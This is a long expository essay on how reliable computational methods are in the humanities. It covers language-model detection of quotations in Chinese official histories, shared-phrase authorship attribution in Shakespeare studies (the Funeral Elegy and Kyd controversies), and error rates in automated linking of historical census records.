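These rows judge the same model output by different standards. The precision of individual models ranges from 56 to 93 per cent when measured by the final decisions, and every model loses between 9 and 23 percentage points when measured by the stricter expert alone. The order of the models hardly changes, so the study is a good guide to which model to choose but a much weaker guide to how many of its finds are real.

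Wang and colleagues argue that the two experts used the same criterion and differed only in strictness, because the stricter one never accepted a candidate that the other had rejected. But the lenient expert rejected only 20 candidates, so the argument depends on those 20. The experts agreed on 56 per cent of the pool, and chance alone would produce 55 per cent agreement given how often each said yes. Wang and colleagues consider chance-corrected measures uninformative when the totals are so lopsided. That is a fair statistical point, but it leaves little evidence that the experts had the same idea of what counts as a borrowing.

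The lenient expert's acceptance rate of 99.4 per cent is surprising, since the study's definition excluded shared topics and common vocabulary. This expert may have defined dependence too broadly, or may have become too used to agreeing with the machine. Mixing deliberately false pairs into the pool would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The third expert, who saw both earlier judgements, sided with the stricter expert in 60 per cent of the disputes, but another arbiter might have applied a different standard.

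Readers can at least see this disagreement. The four Latinists in the *Loci Similes* project decided by consensus, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed at first.

The choice of standard matters more as searches grow. Wang and colleagues chose a cheap model with 88 per cent precision, which had cost $19 to run on the whole test, compared with $853 for the most precise model. They ran it on all twenty-four official histories of China and got 5,766 pairs, of which they expect about one in eight, or roughly 700, to be spurious. If this model's precision also falls by 9 to 23 percentage points under the stricter expert's standard, between 1,200 and 2,000 pairs would be spurious.

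Their main historical finding, that later histories tend to quote the same passage less literally, depends less on that total. The average correlation between closeness and date is −0.15, and it is slightly stronger, at −0.19, among the pairs with the highest model confidence.

Figures from different studies are even harder to compare. Wainstain and Alrahabi (2025), in *Versus*, report 86 per cent precision for their comparison tool, close to the 88 per cent above, but they tested it on five pairs of texts. *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* (2025), a survey of the field, says that evaluation criteria are often ambiguous and that a single standard is unlikely because researchers look for such different things.

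### Convincing explanations

Among the 1,930 pairs that both experts accepted, Wang and colleagues measured agreement on the labels with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The experts mostly agreed on whether a passage was a quotation or a paraphrase (κ = 0.71) and on whether the writer signalled his source (κ = 0.77). They often disagreed about the passage's purpose, giving the same answer 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 39.5 per cent expected by chance (κ = 0.32). Kappa was only 0.27 for the writer's attitude to the source.

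In one passage, a courtier defends the crown prince by calling him diligent and fond of learning, a phrase from the *Analects*. Both experts accepted the quotation, but one thought the courtier was citing an authority to support his claim, and the other thought he was applying Confucius's standard to a living person. The text doesn't settle the question, but a language model still has to choose a label, and it can write an equally fluent defence of either.

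Checking that the quoted words exist in both texts doesn't validate the explanation. All 3,489 candidates had passed this check, but 956 were still rejected in the final decisions. *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* (2026) describes a similar result in an earlier study of biblical Greek, where language models made some new observations but also proposed false dependencies.

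A model may also explain a famous parallel well because its training data includes commentaries that discuss it. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels, describes a way to test for this. Three models received thirteen short passages, some with allusions that critics had already documented and some that imitated McCarthy's style without alluding to anything. A model that explains an allusion in one of the imitations is responding to the style. Thirteen passages, run once per model, are too few to estimate an error rate, but other projects could easily copy the design.

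### Resemblance without borrowing

Philo and the rabbis probably agreed about Noah because both were reading Genesis, not because either borrowed from the other. Searching a large corpus for a shared phrase can show that it was a common formula or the obvious thing to write. Such a search is less useful for detecting a shared source, especially a lost one.

One pair that Wang and colleagues discuss at length may have this problem. In the *Book of Han*, an edict of Emperor Wu recalls that Confucius answered one duke by speaking of attracting people from afar. Wang and colleagues trace this to the *Analects*, where Confucius says that those nearby are pleased and those far away come, and they stress that the two passages share no characters. The passages share none because the edict writes "come" and "far" with variant characters, which a program could normalise.

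The more serious difficulty is that the edict also mentions Confucius's different answers to other dukes. The *Han Feizi*, a philosophical work of the third century BC, tells how three rulers asked Confucius about government and got three different answers, including this one. The edict may draw on that story, or on a collection of sayings that no longer survives. A program that compares only the *Analects* and the *Book of Han* cannot reveal either possibility.

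Programs of this kind also rely on the user to say which text is older. The Latin benchmark treats Statius as the source and Valerius Flaccus as the borrower in 120 of its pairs. The two poets were contemporaries, and classicists have long disagreed about which borrowed from the other.

The dates of the *Analects* are uncertain too. According to Wang and colleagues, the historian Gu Jiegang argued in 1923 that the chapter linking the legendary rulers Yao, Shun and Yu in a succession was a late imitation of archaic style. Their program traced a speech on the transfer of power from that chapter through 22 of the official histories. Gu's argument hardly affects those matches, because the histories are later either way. But if the same speech turned up in another early text, a program set to treat the *Analects* as earlier would report the *Analects* as the source, even if Gu was right.

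## Shared words as evidence of authorship in Shakespeare studies

Scholars looking for allusions usually know who wrote both texts, but many plays and poems of Shakespeare's time appeared anonymously or with only initials, and playwrights often wrote together and imitated each other. Scholars have long used shared words and phrases to work out who wrote what. Since the 1990s, computer programs have found far more of these matches than a person could remember, and some of the resulting attributions have been badly wrong.

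### A poem by "W. S."

In February 1612 a poet who signed himself "W. S." wrote a 578-line elegy for William Peter, a young man from Devon murdered the month before. Thomas Thorpe, who had published Shakespeare's sonnets in 1609, registered the poem for publication.

Donald Foster of Vassar College published a book about the poem in 1989. He had counted its stylistic features by hand and concluded only that there was a possibility, "perhaps even a strong possibility", that Shakespeare wrote it. By his 1996 article *A Funeral Elegy*, he had dropped this caution and said that the poem belonged with Shakespeare's works.

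Much of Foster's new confidence came from SHAXICON, a database he had built. It indexed every word that occurs twelve times or fewer in Shakespeare's 36 plays, such as "unprevailing", or "widow" used as a verb, according to Deseret News' *Elegy attributed to Shakespeare after much ado*. It also recorded which character speaks each word. Foster found that the elegy shared unusually many rare words with plays in which he believed Shakespeare was acting when it was written, especially with the parts he thought Shakespeare played. The idea was that an actor's lines stay in his head and turn up in what he writes.

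This method was ingenious, but it depended on knowing which parts Shakespeare played, and critics thought Foster had given him far more roles than the historical record justifies. The word counts were also small. In *Attributing A Funeral Elegy*, a set of readers' letters about the article, Charles Hieatt corrected one of Foster's percentages from 39.0 to 36.4, or 12 words out of 33. One word more or less would have moved that figure by three points. A. Kent Hieatt noticed that Foster's formula counted repeated words on one side of a division but not on the other.

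Several American editions of Shakespeare's collected works nevertheless printed the poem, and critics began to interpret it as his. Summers (2001), in *W[illiam] S[hakespeare]'s A Funeral Elegy and the Donnean Moment*, for example, used it to compare late Shakespeare with John Donne.

### Tests that the elegy could fail

Foster's 1989 evidence was weaker than it looked, because he already knew the elegy when he chose his seventeen tests for Shakespeare's style. The elegy passed all seventeen, while only two of the other forty samples of elegiac verse passed five or more.

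Foster had identified nine common words that Shakespeare used at a very steady rate, then dropped four of them (*by*, *in*, *to* and *with*) because he thought other writers used them at much the same rate. In a 1991 review, MacDonald P. Jackson, a New Zealand scholar of Elizabethan drama, pointed out that the elegy fell outside Shakespeare's range on all four, and he suspected "unconscious bias". Foster's reason was sensible, but it was a claim about other writers that he could have tested. Craig (2002), in *Common-words frequencies, Shakespeare's style, and the Elegy by W. S.*, tested it and found that *by* separated Shakespeare's plays from other people's better than any of the words Foster had kept.

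Elliott and Valenza (1997), in *Glass Slippers and Seven-League Boots*, objected more generally that Foster had looked for rare habits the elegy shared with Shakespeare without showing that other poets lacked them. One of these habits was using "who" for things, as in "books who". Foster said that almost nobody else did this more than once in a text, but in a spot-check Elliott and Valenza found two or three apparent examples each in Heywood, Daniel, Lodge and Greene.

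They preferred to look for mismatches, and compared their method to Cinderella's slipper. Many women take a size five, so a shoe that fits proves little, but it rules out a woman who takes a size ten. For each test, they measured the range across blocks of verse that Shakespeare certainly wrote, each similar in length to the elegy, and checked whether the elegy fell inside it. The phrase "in the" occurs 23 times in the elegy, compared with 2 to 14 times in blocks of Shakespeare's poems of the same length and 1 to 8 times in blocks of verse from his late plays.

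The elegy failed 13 of 22 tests. If each test wrongly rejected 5 per cent of genuine Shakespeare, a genuine poem would fail about one of the 22 on average. Some of the tests probably overlap, so the 13 failures are not all independent evidence, but overlap could hardly explain a gap that large.

Exclusion has its own weakness, because it relies on knowing how much an author's style can vary. *A Lover's Complaint*, which Thorpe printed with the sonnets as Shakespeare's, also failed six tests. Elliott and Valenza took this as a reason to doubt that Shakespeare wrote it and to remove it from their sample. If he did write it, removing it made their estimate of his stylistic range too narrow.

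Craig's study shows that a narrow pass can depend on how the texts were prepared. He reran five of Foster's common-word tests on texts prepared slightly differently. Foster's figure for "that" in *The Tempest* is 190, while Craig's is 206, mainly because Craig expanded "that's" to "that is". Both ways of counting are reasonable, but on Craig's texts the elegy failed two of the five tests it had passed on Foster's.

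### How Foster explained away John Ford

In May 2002 Gilles Monsarrat published an article arguing that the playwright John Ford wrote the elegy. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader*, he recognised Ford's philosophical outlook and tricks of style while translating the poem for a French edition of Shakespeare. *Smoking Guns and Silver Bullets* (Elliott and Valenza, 2001) lists Brian Vickers and Richard Kennedy alongside Monsarrat as having reached the same conclusion. In June 2002 Foster told a Shakespeare discussion list that he had changed his mind.

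The elegy's words had always been hard to reconcile with Shakespeare's authorship. The speaker refers to his "endangered youth" and seems to hope to live down a scandal. Shakespeare was in his late forties in 1612, while Ford was about twenty-five. Foster had admitted in 1989 that some readers might find this an insurmountable objection.

Foster's electronic texts did include several works by or attributed to Ford, among them a funeral elegy of 1606. Foster had also found the "books who" habit more than once in only two other playwrights. Ford was one of them, and Foster thought he had learned it from Shakespeare. After his concession, Foster wrote that he had identified Ford as W. S.'s "most ardent imitator". He had not thought Ford could be W. S., because Ford knew the Peter family and would hardly have tried to deceive them in a funeral poem.

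Foster also found that the elegy shared many words with Elizabeth Cary's play *The Tragedy of Mariam*, which was still unpublished, and concluded that W. S. had read it. James Hirsh, one of the letter-writers, argued from the same match that W. S. was Cary. She is unlikely to have written the elegy, but Hirsh had found an inconsistency in Foster's reasoning. Foster took words shared with Shakespeare as evidence that W. S. was Shakespeare, but words shared with Cary or Ford as evidence that one writer had read the other. He could not determine from the counts which explanation was right in each case.

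The computer tests of 1997 gave better reasons for rejecting the elegy than many readers had. Those readers thought it too dull for Shakespeare, which is poor evidence, since good poets write dull poems. Foster defends internal evidence, meaning evidence from the wording of a text, arguing that Monsarrat's case relies on it too. He has had successes with it, such as identifying the anonymous author of the political novel *Primary Colors*. In his concession, he predicted that Monsarrat's case would win, but said there was not enough evidence to convict Ford beyond reasonable doubt.

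### Forty-six phrases found nowhere else

A program that checks thousands of phrases will find many rare matches by coincidence, however unlikely each one seems on its own.

Suppose an anonymous play contains 5,000 fairly rare phrases, and none of the ten candidate authors wrote it. The candidates have equal amounts of surviving text, and each phrase has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one candidate's works. One candidate, A, will share about 50 of the phrases by chance (5,000 × 0.01). The chance that the other nine all lack a particular phrase is 0.99⁹, or about 91 per cent. So about 46 of the play's phrases will appear in A's works but not in those of the other nine.

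A list of 46 phrases found only in A and the anonymous play would look overwhelming in an article. But B would have about 46 as well, and so would everybody else. The luckiest of the ten would typically have about 56. What matters is how A compares with the others:

| Phrases shared only with | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible result | 46 | 51 | 40 | 45 |
| Another possible result | 46 | 12 | 9 | 15 |

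A scholar who searches only for A finds the same 46 phrases in both cases, but they are evidence for A only in the second.

Scholars of the period have long recommended a "negative check", which means looking up each shared phrase to see who else used it. This removes common phrases but not the 46, which pass the check by definition. For those, the scholar has to repeat the whole search for each rival author and count the results.

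### Thomas Kyd's growing list of plays

Thomas Kyd, who died in 1594, wrote *The Spanish Tragedy*. Scholars generally also credit him with *Soliman and Perseda* and with *Cornelia*, a translation from French. Brian Vickers, a British literary scholar and one of those who identified Ford as the elegy's author, has argued since 2008 that Kyd wrote a good deal more. Vickers's list includes *Arden of Faversham*, a play about a real murder, *King Leir*, *Fair Em*, and parts of *Henry VI, Part 1* and *Edward III*.

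For *Edward III*, Vickers used Pl@giarism, a program the University of Maastricht developed to catch cheating students. It lists every run of three words in one text and looks for the same runs in others. Witmore (2009) explains that Vickers considered some of these runs ordinary grammar and others a writer's "fingerprint". Two authors would usually share about 20 matches. Vickers found 200 with Shakespeare's earlier works and another 200 with Kyd's, according to the History News Network's *Shakespeare Wrote It?*. He concluded that the two men had written the play together.

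Comparing the 200 matches with the 20 is useful only if both counts come from similar texts. Searching twice as much text will produce more matches whoever wrote it, and two history plays will share phrases about kings and battles. The natural control would be to run the same search on Marlowe, Peele and other playwrights of the time, using similar amounts of text.

Jackson made this kind of objection to the enlarged Kyd canon, saying that Vickers had searched for links with Kyd without searching equally for links with rival authors. Jackson is a party to the dispute, having assigned part of *Arden* to Shakespeare since 1963, but his objection is right, and it also applies to some of the older evidence. Vickers's *Arden of Faversham*, on his website, lists phrases that the play shares with Kyd, taken from three scholars who argued for Kyd's authorship between 1903 and 1948. In *Recognizing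 Kyd* (2024), Vickers says that one of them, Paul Rubow, "settled the attribution" with over a hundred such matches. Vickers fairly complains that Jackson ignored Rubow's work, but Rubow was looking for Kyd, and his matches do not show how many he would have found by looking for Marlowe.

In *Shakespeare and Arden of Faversham*, McCarthy (2013) used plagiarism software to compare *Arden* with Shakespeare's works and found evidence that Shakespeare might have written part of the play.

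### The twelfth phrase on the list

Vickers also argued that Shakespeare wrote the 320 lines added to *The Spanish Tragedy* in 1602. He listed 116 phrases that he said occur in these lines and in Shakespeare but in no other play in his collection of about 400. In *Instructive failures in authorship attribution by shared phrases in large textual corpora*, Egan looked up the first twelve phrases in two large databases that other scholars can use.

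The first eleven all occur elsewhere. "Run to the", for instance, is in Marlowe's *The Jew of Malta* and appears 2,269 times in books printed before 1700. "Strange dream" is in several plays by Marston and Webster. Only the twelfth phrase, "me a taper" used in a command, passed, though Vickers had missed an example in Shakespeare's *Antony and Cleopatra*.

Egan searched prose and poetry as well as plays, which Vickers had not claimed to do. The wider search explains little of the result, because for nine of the eleven phrases Egan names at least one play or masque containing it. He checked only the first eleven of the 116 phrases, and more of the rest could be unique. But if half of the 116 were unique and the list were in random order, the chance that none of the first eleven was unique would be about 1 in 3,450.

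Vickers's collection was private, so nobody could tell whether it lacked those plays or his searches had missed the phrases in them. Egan thinks Shakespeare probably wrote at least some of the additions, because other scholars have reached that conclusion by different methods. An attribution can therefore be correct even when the list of parallels offered for it is bad.

The same caution applies to Kyd. In *Elevating Thomas Watson*, Freebury-Jones defends Kyd as sole author of *Arden* and cites several other scholars who have supported the attribution with counts of repeated phrases, studies of verse rhythm and statistical tests of vocabulary. These studies are a better defence than Rubow's list, particularly those that do not rely on shared phrases. Freebury-Jones also says that critics have challenged every publication that claims to rule Kyd out. However, Egan notes that Catherine Richardson,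 a recent editor of *Arden*, sees two distinct patterns of writing in the play, which doesn't fit a single author.

### Large and small canons

Freebury-Jones was replying to Gary Taylor, a general editor of the *New Oxford Shakespeare*, who had proposed that Thomas Watson wrote about four-fifths of *Arden* and Shakespeare the rest. Watson was a distinguished Latin poet, but no English play by him survives.

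Part of Taylor's case is biographical. Watson was arrested in 1589 after a sword fight, and in *Arden* the murderers try to draw their victim into a brawl. Freebury-Jones points out that the playwright could have taken this from Holinshed's *Chronicles*, the play's main source, where the murderers plan to pick a quarrel. Many Elizabethan writers also got into fights, so treating the brawl as evidence for Watson is the same mistake as relying on a one-sided phrase search.

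In *Arden of Faversham, the authorship problem* (2021), Vickers argues that Taylor's way of counting favours Watson because so little of his English writing survives. Taylor divided the number of words searched by the number of matches found. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an anonymous play has 100 phrases of interest, and any 20,000 words by any author have a 20 per cent chance of containing each one:

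| | Small canon | Large canon |
|---|---|---|
| Words searched | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Different phrases found | 20 | 89 |
| Words searched per phrase found | 1,000 | about 2,240 |

Although both authors use the phrases equally often, the total number of matches makes the one with the large canon look much more likely to have written the text. The number of words per match favors the one with the small canon, because a long search keeps finding phrases that it has already counted. Vickers's criticism is therefore sound in principle. It should also concern anyone who uses such rates to argue for Kyd, since his undisputed canon is small too.

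The straightforward remedy is to compare equal amounts of text by each author, but this leaves very little text when one candidate is Watson.

### George North's manuscript

McCarthy later used plagiarism software to look for Shakespeare's sources. In 2018 he and June Schlueter published an edition of a treatise on rebellion that George North wrote in 1576 and never printed. They argued that Shakespeare drew on the treatise in many plays.

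McCarthy and Schlueter's best-known example is the speech that opens *Richard III*. Within a few lines Richard uses "glass", "proportion", "feature", "nature", "deformed", "world" and "shadow", and North uses the same words in a short passage about people who see that they are ugly. As a negative check, McCarthy and Schlueter searched a very large collection of early English books and reported that almost no other work had these words so close together.

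This is a serious reply to the charge of coincidence, but it is weaker than it seems. The words were chosen because both passages contain them. Almost any set of seven or eight words from a speech will be hard to find together elsewhere, so a search for that exact set was likely to find almost nothing. The subject also explains some of the overlap, since a writer describing an ugly man looking at himself will probably need "glass", "feature" and "deformed".

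A fairer control would start with other treatises of the same length and period, preferably some that Shakespeare could not have seen. The same software would compare each of them, and North's, with all of Shakespeare's plays, and someone who did not know which treatise was North's would pick out the most striking clusters. If North's treatise produced many more than the others, that would be good evidence that Shakespeare knew it. Historians would still have to explain how he came to see an unprinted manuscript. The shared words might also come from a book that both men had read.

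### Trying a method on known plays

Researchers can test all these methods on plays whose authors are known, but they have to treat each play as if it were anonymous. They remove it from its author's works, so that it cannot match itself, and prepare all the texts the same way. The test should also include plays by writers who are not candidates, because the real author of an anonymous play may not be a candidate either.

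Elliott and Valenza's results for whole plays are an example of clear separation between Shakespeare and other writers. Out of 51 tests, 32 plays that Shakespeare certainly wrote each failed between zero and three, while plays by other writers each failed between 8 and 28. Shakespeare's low numbers are partly a result of how the tests were chosen, because Elliott and Valenza kept only those that nearly all of his plays passed. With 32 plays, they could easily have set a few aside before choosing the tests, which would have given a fairer estimate of how often the method rejects genuine work.

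Nobody can properly test an attribution method on Kyd, because he has only three accepted plays, one of them a translation. Even if a method named Kyd correctly all three times, its true success rate might be low. A method that is right only 37 per cent of the time would still get all three right about once in twenty tries. A contributor to the discussion list SHAKSPER (2018) says that his team left Kyd out of a 2016 study because too little work is securely attributed to him. Adding *Arden* and *King Leir* to Kyd's accepted works would provide more text, but it would make any later test of whether he wrote *Arden* circular.

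## Linking people across historical censuses

A census lists nearly everybody in a country at one moment, but many historical questions are about what happened to those people later. To learn whether poor men's sons earned more than their fathers, for example, a historian has to find each boy again as an adult in a later census. The US government opens each census to the public after 72 years, so researchers can now search the names of all 132 million people in the 1940 census, the first to record wages.

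Record linkage means finding the same person in two sets of records, and researchers call each accepted match a link. Historical censuses have no identity numbers, so a program has to rely mostly on names, ages and birthplaces.

### Looking for Paul Coulter

Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, give a real example. The 1915 Iowa census lists Paul Coulter, aged 3, born in Kansas. The 1940 census has two men who might be him, both called Paul and both born in Kansas:

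| Surname in 1940 | Age | Implied birth year | Distance from "Coulter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coater | 28 | 1912 | 0.121 |
| Courter | 29 | 1911 | 0.067 |

The last column is the Jaro-Winkler distance, a common measure of how different two spellings are. To calculate it, we first find the names' similarity, starting with the average of three fractions: the matching letters as a share of the first name, the matching letters as a share of the second, and the share of matching letters that are in the same order. Coulter and Courter have six matching letters, all in order, so the average is (6/7 + 6/7 + 1) / 3, or 0.905. Each letter the names share at the start, up to four, then adds a tenth of the difference between that average and 1. These names share their first three letters, which raises the similarity to 0.933. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.067.

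One of the rules that Abramitzky and colleagues tested accepts distances up to 0.1. It would link Paul Coulter to Courter, the only candidate within that limit. A rule requiring identical spelling would link him to nobody. In their own comparison, a program that weighs names and ages together linked him to Courter, while the person linking by hand chose Coater, whose age matches exactly. Either could be right, or neither, since the boy might have died or emigrated before 1940.

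The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Changing one letter adds more distance in a short name, so Smith and Smyth are 0.106 apart and do not count as a match, although Courter and Coulter do.

### Demanding a unique match

The best-known rule, which Abramitzky developed with Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson, works in four steps:

1. Keep only people in the first census whose combination of name, birth year and birthplace is unique.
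2. Look in the second census for the same name, birthplace and birth year. Accept a single match, and drop the person if there are several.
3. If there is no match, allow the birth year to differ by one year and then by two, again accepting only a single match.
4. Repeat the search from the second census to the first, and keep the links that both searches produce.

The third step is necessary because people often rounded their ages or didn't know them. A stricter version drops anyone who shares a name with someone born within two years of them.

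Some linking programs convert names to codes based on how they sound before comparing them, which catches misspellings but can treat "Meyer" and "Moore" as the same name. Others estimate the probability that two records describe the same person, and accept the best candidate only if its probability is high and the runner-up's is low. Still others use a sample of links made by hand to set how much weight each difference between records should get.

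Also matching on county or occupation would settle many doubtful cases, but it would favour people who stayed in the same place or job, which is a serious problem in a study of who moved. Most rules also leave out women, because they usually changed their surnames at marriage. *A long view of social mobility in Scotland*, which links boys in the 1871 census to men in 1901, required exact agreement on name, age, county and parish of birth. It found only about 20 per cent of the men it could have, but that still gave 96,046 links.

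### How many links were wrong

The share of people linked is a poor measure of link quality. Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* that a program pairing people at random could link everybody and produce a perfectly representative sample, but nearly all the links would be false.

They tested several common methods by searching the 1940 census for 42,869 boys with birth certificates from Ohio and North Carolina. Two trained people had independently searched for each boy, and three more reviewed the cases where they disagreed. When a program's link differed from the one made by hand, reviewers saw both in a blind "police line-up" with other close candidates, and could accept or reject any of them.

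Bailey and colleagues also made a synthetic test set by introducing errors into the names and ages from the birth certificates, removing 15 per cent of the boys and adding other boys from neighbouring states who could not be correct matches. The third test used Union Army veterans whom genealogists had traced to the 1900 census.

| Method | Boys linked | False links, boys | False links, synthetic data | False links, veterans |
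|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon names only | 28% | 25% | 27% | 23% |
| Unique match on name and age | 42% | 32% | 33% | 24% |
| Trained on hand links from Iowa | 52% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
| Probability score, lenient | 46% | 37% | 29% | 21% |
| Probability score, strict | 28% | 15% | 11% | 10% |

Reviewers rejected between 15 and 37 per cent of the programs' links for the boys. They may have been too strict, since the project told its staff to reject any link they were not completely certain of. But the synthetic data, which did not rely on anyone's judgement, gave fairly similar rates, though those rates depend on how realistic the invented errors were.

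In the two probability-score rows, the lenient setting linked another 18 per cent of the boys, but the share of all the boys linked correctly rose only from 24 to 29 per cent. About seven in ten of the additional links were false.

Comparing middle initials helped more than most refinements. When both records had a middle initial and the two differed, at least 87 per cent of the links were false. Dropping these links cut the uncommon-names method's share of false links from 25 to 20 per cent and lost almost no correct ones. But the reviewers had also looked at middle names, so this test partly measures whether the program followed the same rule they did.

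### Who was linked to the wrong person

False links were more common among boys whose parents had short names. In the 1940 census, people with longer names tended to have more schooling and higher wages, which suggests that the programs made more mistakes with poorer families. Other patterns varied by method. The program trained on Iowa links made more mistakes with boys who had many siblings, while the unique-match rule made fewer. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every set of links.

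The people a method links may also differ from the population as a whole. In *Wealth and Child Mortality in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, linked couples had about 15 per cent more wealth than couples in the census as a whole. The study suggests that richer couples may have been more likely to survive until the next census. If so, reweighting the sample to match the first census would make it less representative of the survivors.

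### What false links did to estimates of mobility

Economists often measure mobility between generations with the income elasticity, the percentage difference in sons' income that goes with a 1 per cent difference in fathers' income. At an elasticity of 0.24, sons whose fathers earned 10 per cent more earned about 2.4 per cent more. A lower elasticity means more mobility, because a father's income mattered less.

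If a program links a boy to the wrong man, it compares a father's wages with those of somebody else's son. Suppose a share *e* of the links is false. If fathers and sons have the same average incomes and spread of incomes in the true and false links, then

measured elasticity = (1 − *e*) × elasticity in true links + *e* × elasticity in false links.

If false links are random, the second term is zero. A 20 per cent share of false links would then lower the estimated elasticity from its true value of 0.24 to 0.19, making the past look more mobile than it was.

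Bailey and colleagues used the same fathers and changed only the method of finding their sons. The hand links gave an elasticity of 0.24. When methods kept several tied candidates, such as all the John Smiths of the right age, 50 to 67 per cent of the links were false and the elasticities were between 0.11 and 0.19. For the methods in the table above, the elasticity was at most 20 per cent below the hand-linked figure according to the accepted manuscript, but up to 29 per cent below it according to the published abstract.

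Fewer false links did not always mean a more accurate estimate. The strict probability score had the fewest false links but gave an estimate 20 per cent too low. Reweighting its sample to resemble all the boys halved the gap, so part of the error came from which boys it had linked. The program trained on hand links had many more false links, yet its elasticity was statistically indistinguishable from 0.24, apparently because the wrong men it chose had incomes much like those of the right ones.

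When Bailey and colleagues removed the false links, the different methods gave similar elasticities, about 0.23. This is the study's best evidence that false links, rather than the make-up of the samples, caused most of the distortion. The distortion may also affect the larger historical claim that Americans had a better chance of rising above their fathers in the early twentieth century than later. Bailey and colleagues cite Zachary Ward, who corrected for errors in linking and in the coding of occupations and found that mobility may instead have risen over the century.

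### The case for automated linking

Abramitzky and colleagues, writing at the same time as Bailey's team, concluded that automated methods perform well. In the version of their paper published in 2021, they report that several of these methods have false-match rates below 5 per cent.

That figure comes from a comparison with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where users attach records to a shared family tree. The unique-match rule linked about 11 million men between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. FamilySearch users had also linked 3.39 million of these men, and the two sets of links agreed 95.2 per cent of the time. Agreement was 97.1 per cent for the stricter version of the rule and 97.6 per cent for the probability score.

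These users often know a good deal about their own families, so their agreement is some evidence that a link is correct. But the comparison covers only men whom a user had found in both censuses, which leaves out those who died or emigrated between them. A program can easily link such a man to someone else with the same name. Suppose a program makes 1,000 links. Of these, 800 are for men who are in the later census, and 40 of those links are false. The other 200 are for men who had died or left, so all of them are false. The true error rate is 24 per cent, but a comparison limited to the 800 would give a rate of 5 per cent.

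The same paper's test on Union Army veterans found higher error rates, although genealogists had traced every man in it to the later census. One reason is that the program saw only a sample of the population in the first set of records. A veteran could look unique there and still have a namesake who never served. The results, converted here to precision and recall, were roughly:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
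|---|---|---|
| Probability score | 85–95% | 5–30% |
| Unique match, stricter versions | about 90% | 25–30% |
| Unique match, looser versions | 75–80% | about 35% |
| Trained on hand links | 70–83% | 50–60% |
| People using the same information | about 75% | about 63% |

A researcher can choose a method that makes few false links, but it will miss most of the true ones. Keeping only the links on which five automated methods agreed raised precision to about 96 per cent and lowered recall further. Bailey and colleagues also found that combining methods reduced errors, and they recommend it.

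For studies of mobility, giving up some recall for precision is usually better. Economists can work with a small sample, and can reweight it if they know how the linked people differ from the rest. Adding more links of the same poor quality would leave the bias in place. Someone compiling a list of possible relatives to check by hand might reasonably prefer more links, even if more of them are wrong.

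The two teams disagree less about the numbers than their conclusions suggest. Abramitzky and colleagues say their results for the veterans are similar to Bailey's when both use the same method. Their main objection concerns the boys, because a link that reviewers rejected might still be correct.

### How good is linking by hand?

The people in the last row of the table were an undergraduate and James Feigenbaum, who co-wrote the paper. They saw only names, birth years and birthplaces, and about a quarter of their links disagreed with the genealogists'. Bailey's team estimated that about 4 per cent of their own hand links were wrong. Their linkers also had little information, but they worked from birth certificates with full names and exact dates, received about 30 hours of training with feedback, and left more than half of the boys unlinked. Part of the evidence for the 4 per cent comes from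 boys whom genealogists had also linked, so that part has the same weakness as the FamilySearch comparison.

The genealogists who traced the veterans could consult pension files, obituaries and gravestones, and often spent days on one man. Few projects can do this. Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that even the quick method, at four or five links a minute, would take more than 30 years to link 40 million men twice over. That seems to assume working day and night, and at 2,000 hours a year one person would need nearly 150 years.

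When people and programs had the same information, they agreed on more than 90 per cent of links. In a sample of men from the 1915 Iowa census, the links made by each method also gave similar income elasticities, mostly between 0.15 and 0.20. A researcher would therefore reach much the same result with either method, but that result could still be wrong, because a person and a program can both pick the same wrong namesake.

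### Family trees and language models

Newer datasets combine these approaches. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) follows African American siblings from childhood to adulthood using the Census Tree, which includes links from FamilySearch users, predictions from a program trained on those links, and links made by older automated methods and by hand. Birth, marriage and death records often give a woman's maiden name or her parents' names, so researchers can follow many women after they married.

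Those documents are an improvement because they add evidence that the two census entries lack. But a program trained on FamilySearch links will tend to repeat the mistakes of FamilySearch's users, and checking it against other links by the same users won't reveal those mistakes. The program may also be less accurate for people whose descendants never researched them. In a better test, genealogists would trace a random sample of people from the census, including some with no known descendants, without seeing the program's answers.

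Language models can help when two records use different words for the same thing. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests a program called EnsembleLink on five matching tasks. One task is to match occupations in the 1940 census to a standard list, so that "minister" goes under "clergymen". The study checks the answers against codes assigned by hand by staff at IPUMS, a census data project. It also compares EnsembleLink with two established linkage programs at their default settings and with fuzzylink, which uses GPT-5.2. Fuzzylink normally uses the language model to label pairs from the test data, which gives it an advantage, so the study reports fuzzylink's results with and without this step.

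EnsembleLink can run without any labelled examples by accepting its best candidate whenever the estimated probability is at least 0.5. This lowered its average F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by only 1.5 points. The result is encouraging for sorting occupations, but it is little evidence of how well the method would link people. A language model may be able to use its training to match "minister" with "clergyman", and perhaps Peggy with Margaret, but it has no comparable basis for judging whether Paul Coulter became Paul Courter. Datasets for testing programs that link people include *ICE-ID* (2025), which uses Icelandic census records, but success on those records may not carry over to countries with different naming customs.

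### What checking a sample can do

Nobody can review millions of links one by one, so Bailey and colleagues advise researchers to examine a sample closely. Suppose a project has 100,000 links, and a genealogist checks 400 chosen at random and finds 80 false. The estimated error rate is 20 per cent, with a margin of about four points either way, so the project probably contains between 16,000 and 24,000 false links. A sample of 400 would give nearly the same margin for ten million links, so a larger project needs little extra checking.

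But the genealogist has identified only 80 of the false links. After the project removes them, about 19,900 false links remain among the 99,600 that nobody checked, and each unchecked link still has an estimated 20 per cent chance of being false.

The sample can still help improve the unchecked links if the errors have something in common. If most of the 80 errors involve conflicting middle initials, the researcher can drop every link with that conflict and then check a fresh sample. Bailey and colleagues say that many of the false links in their study were easy to recognise. If errors are concentrated among poor families, the researcher also needs to check enough links from those families to measure their error rate separately.

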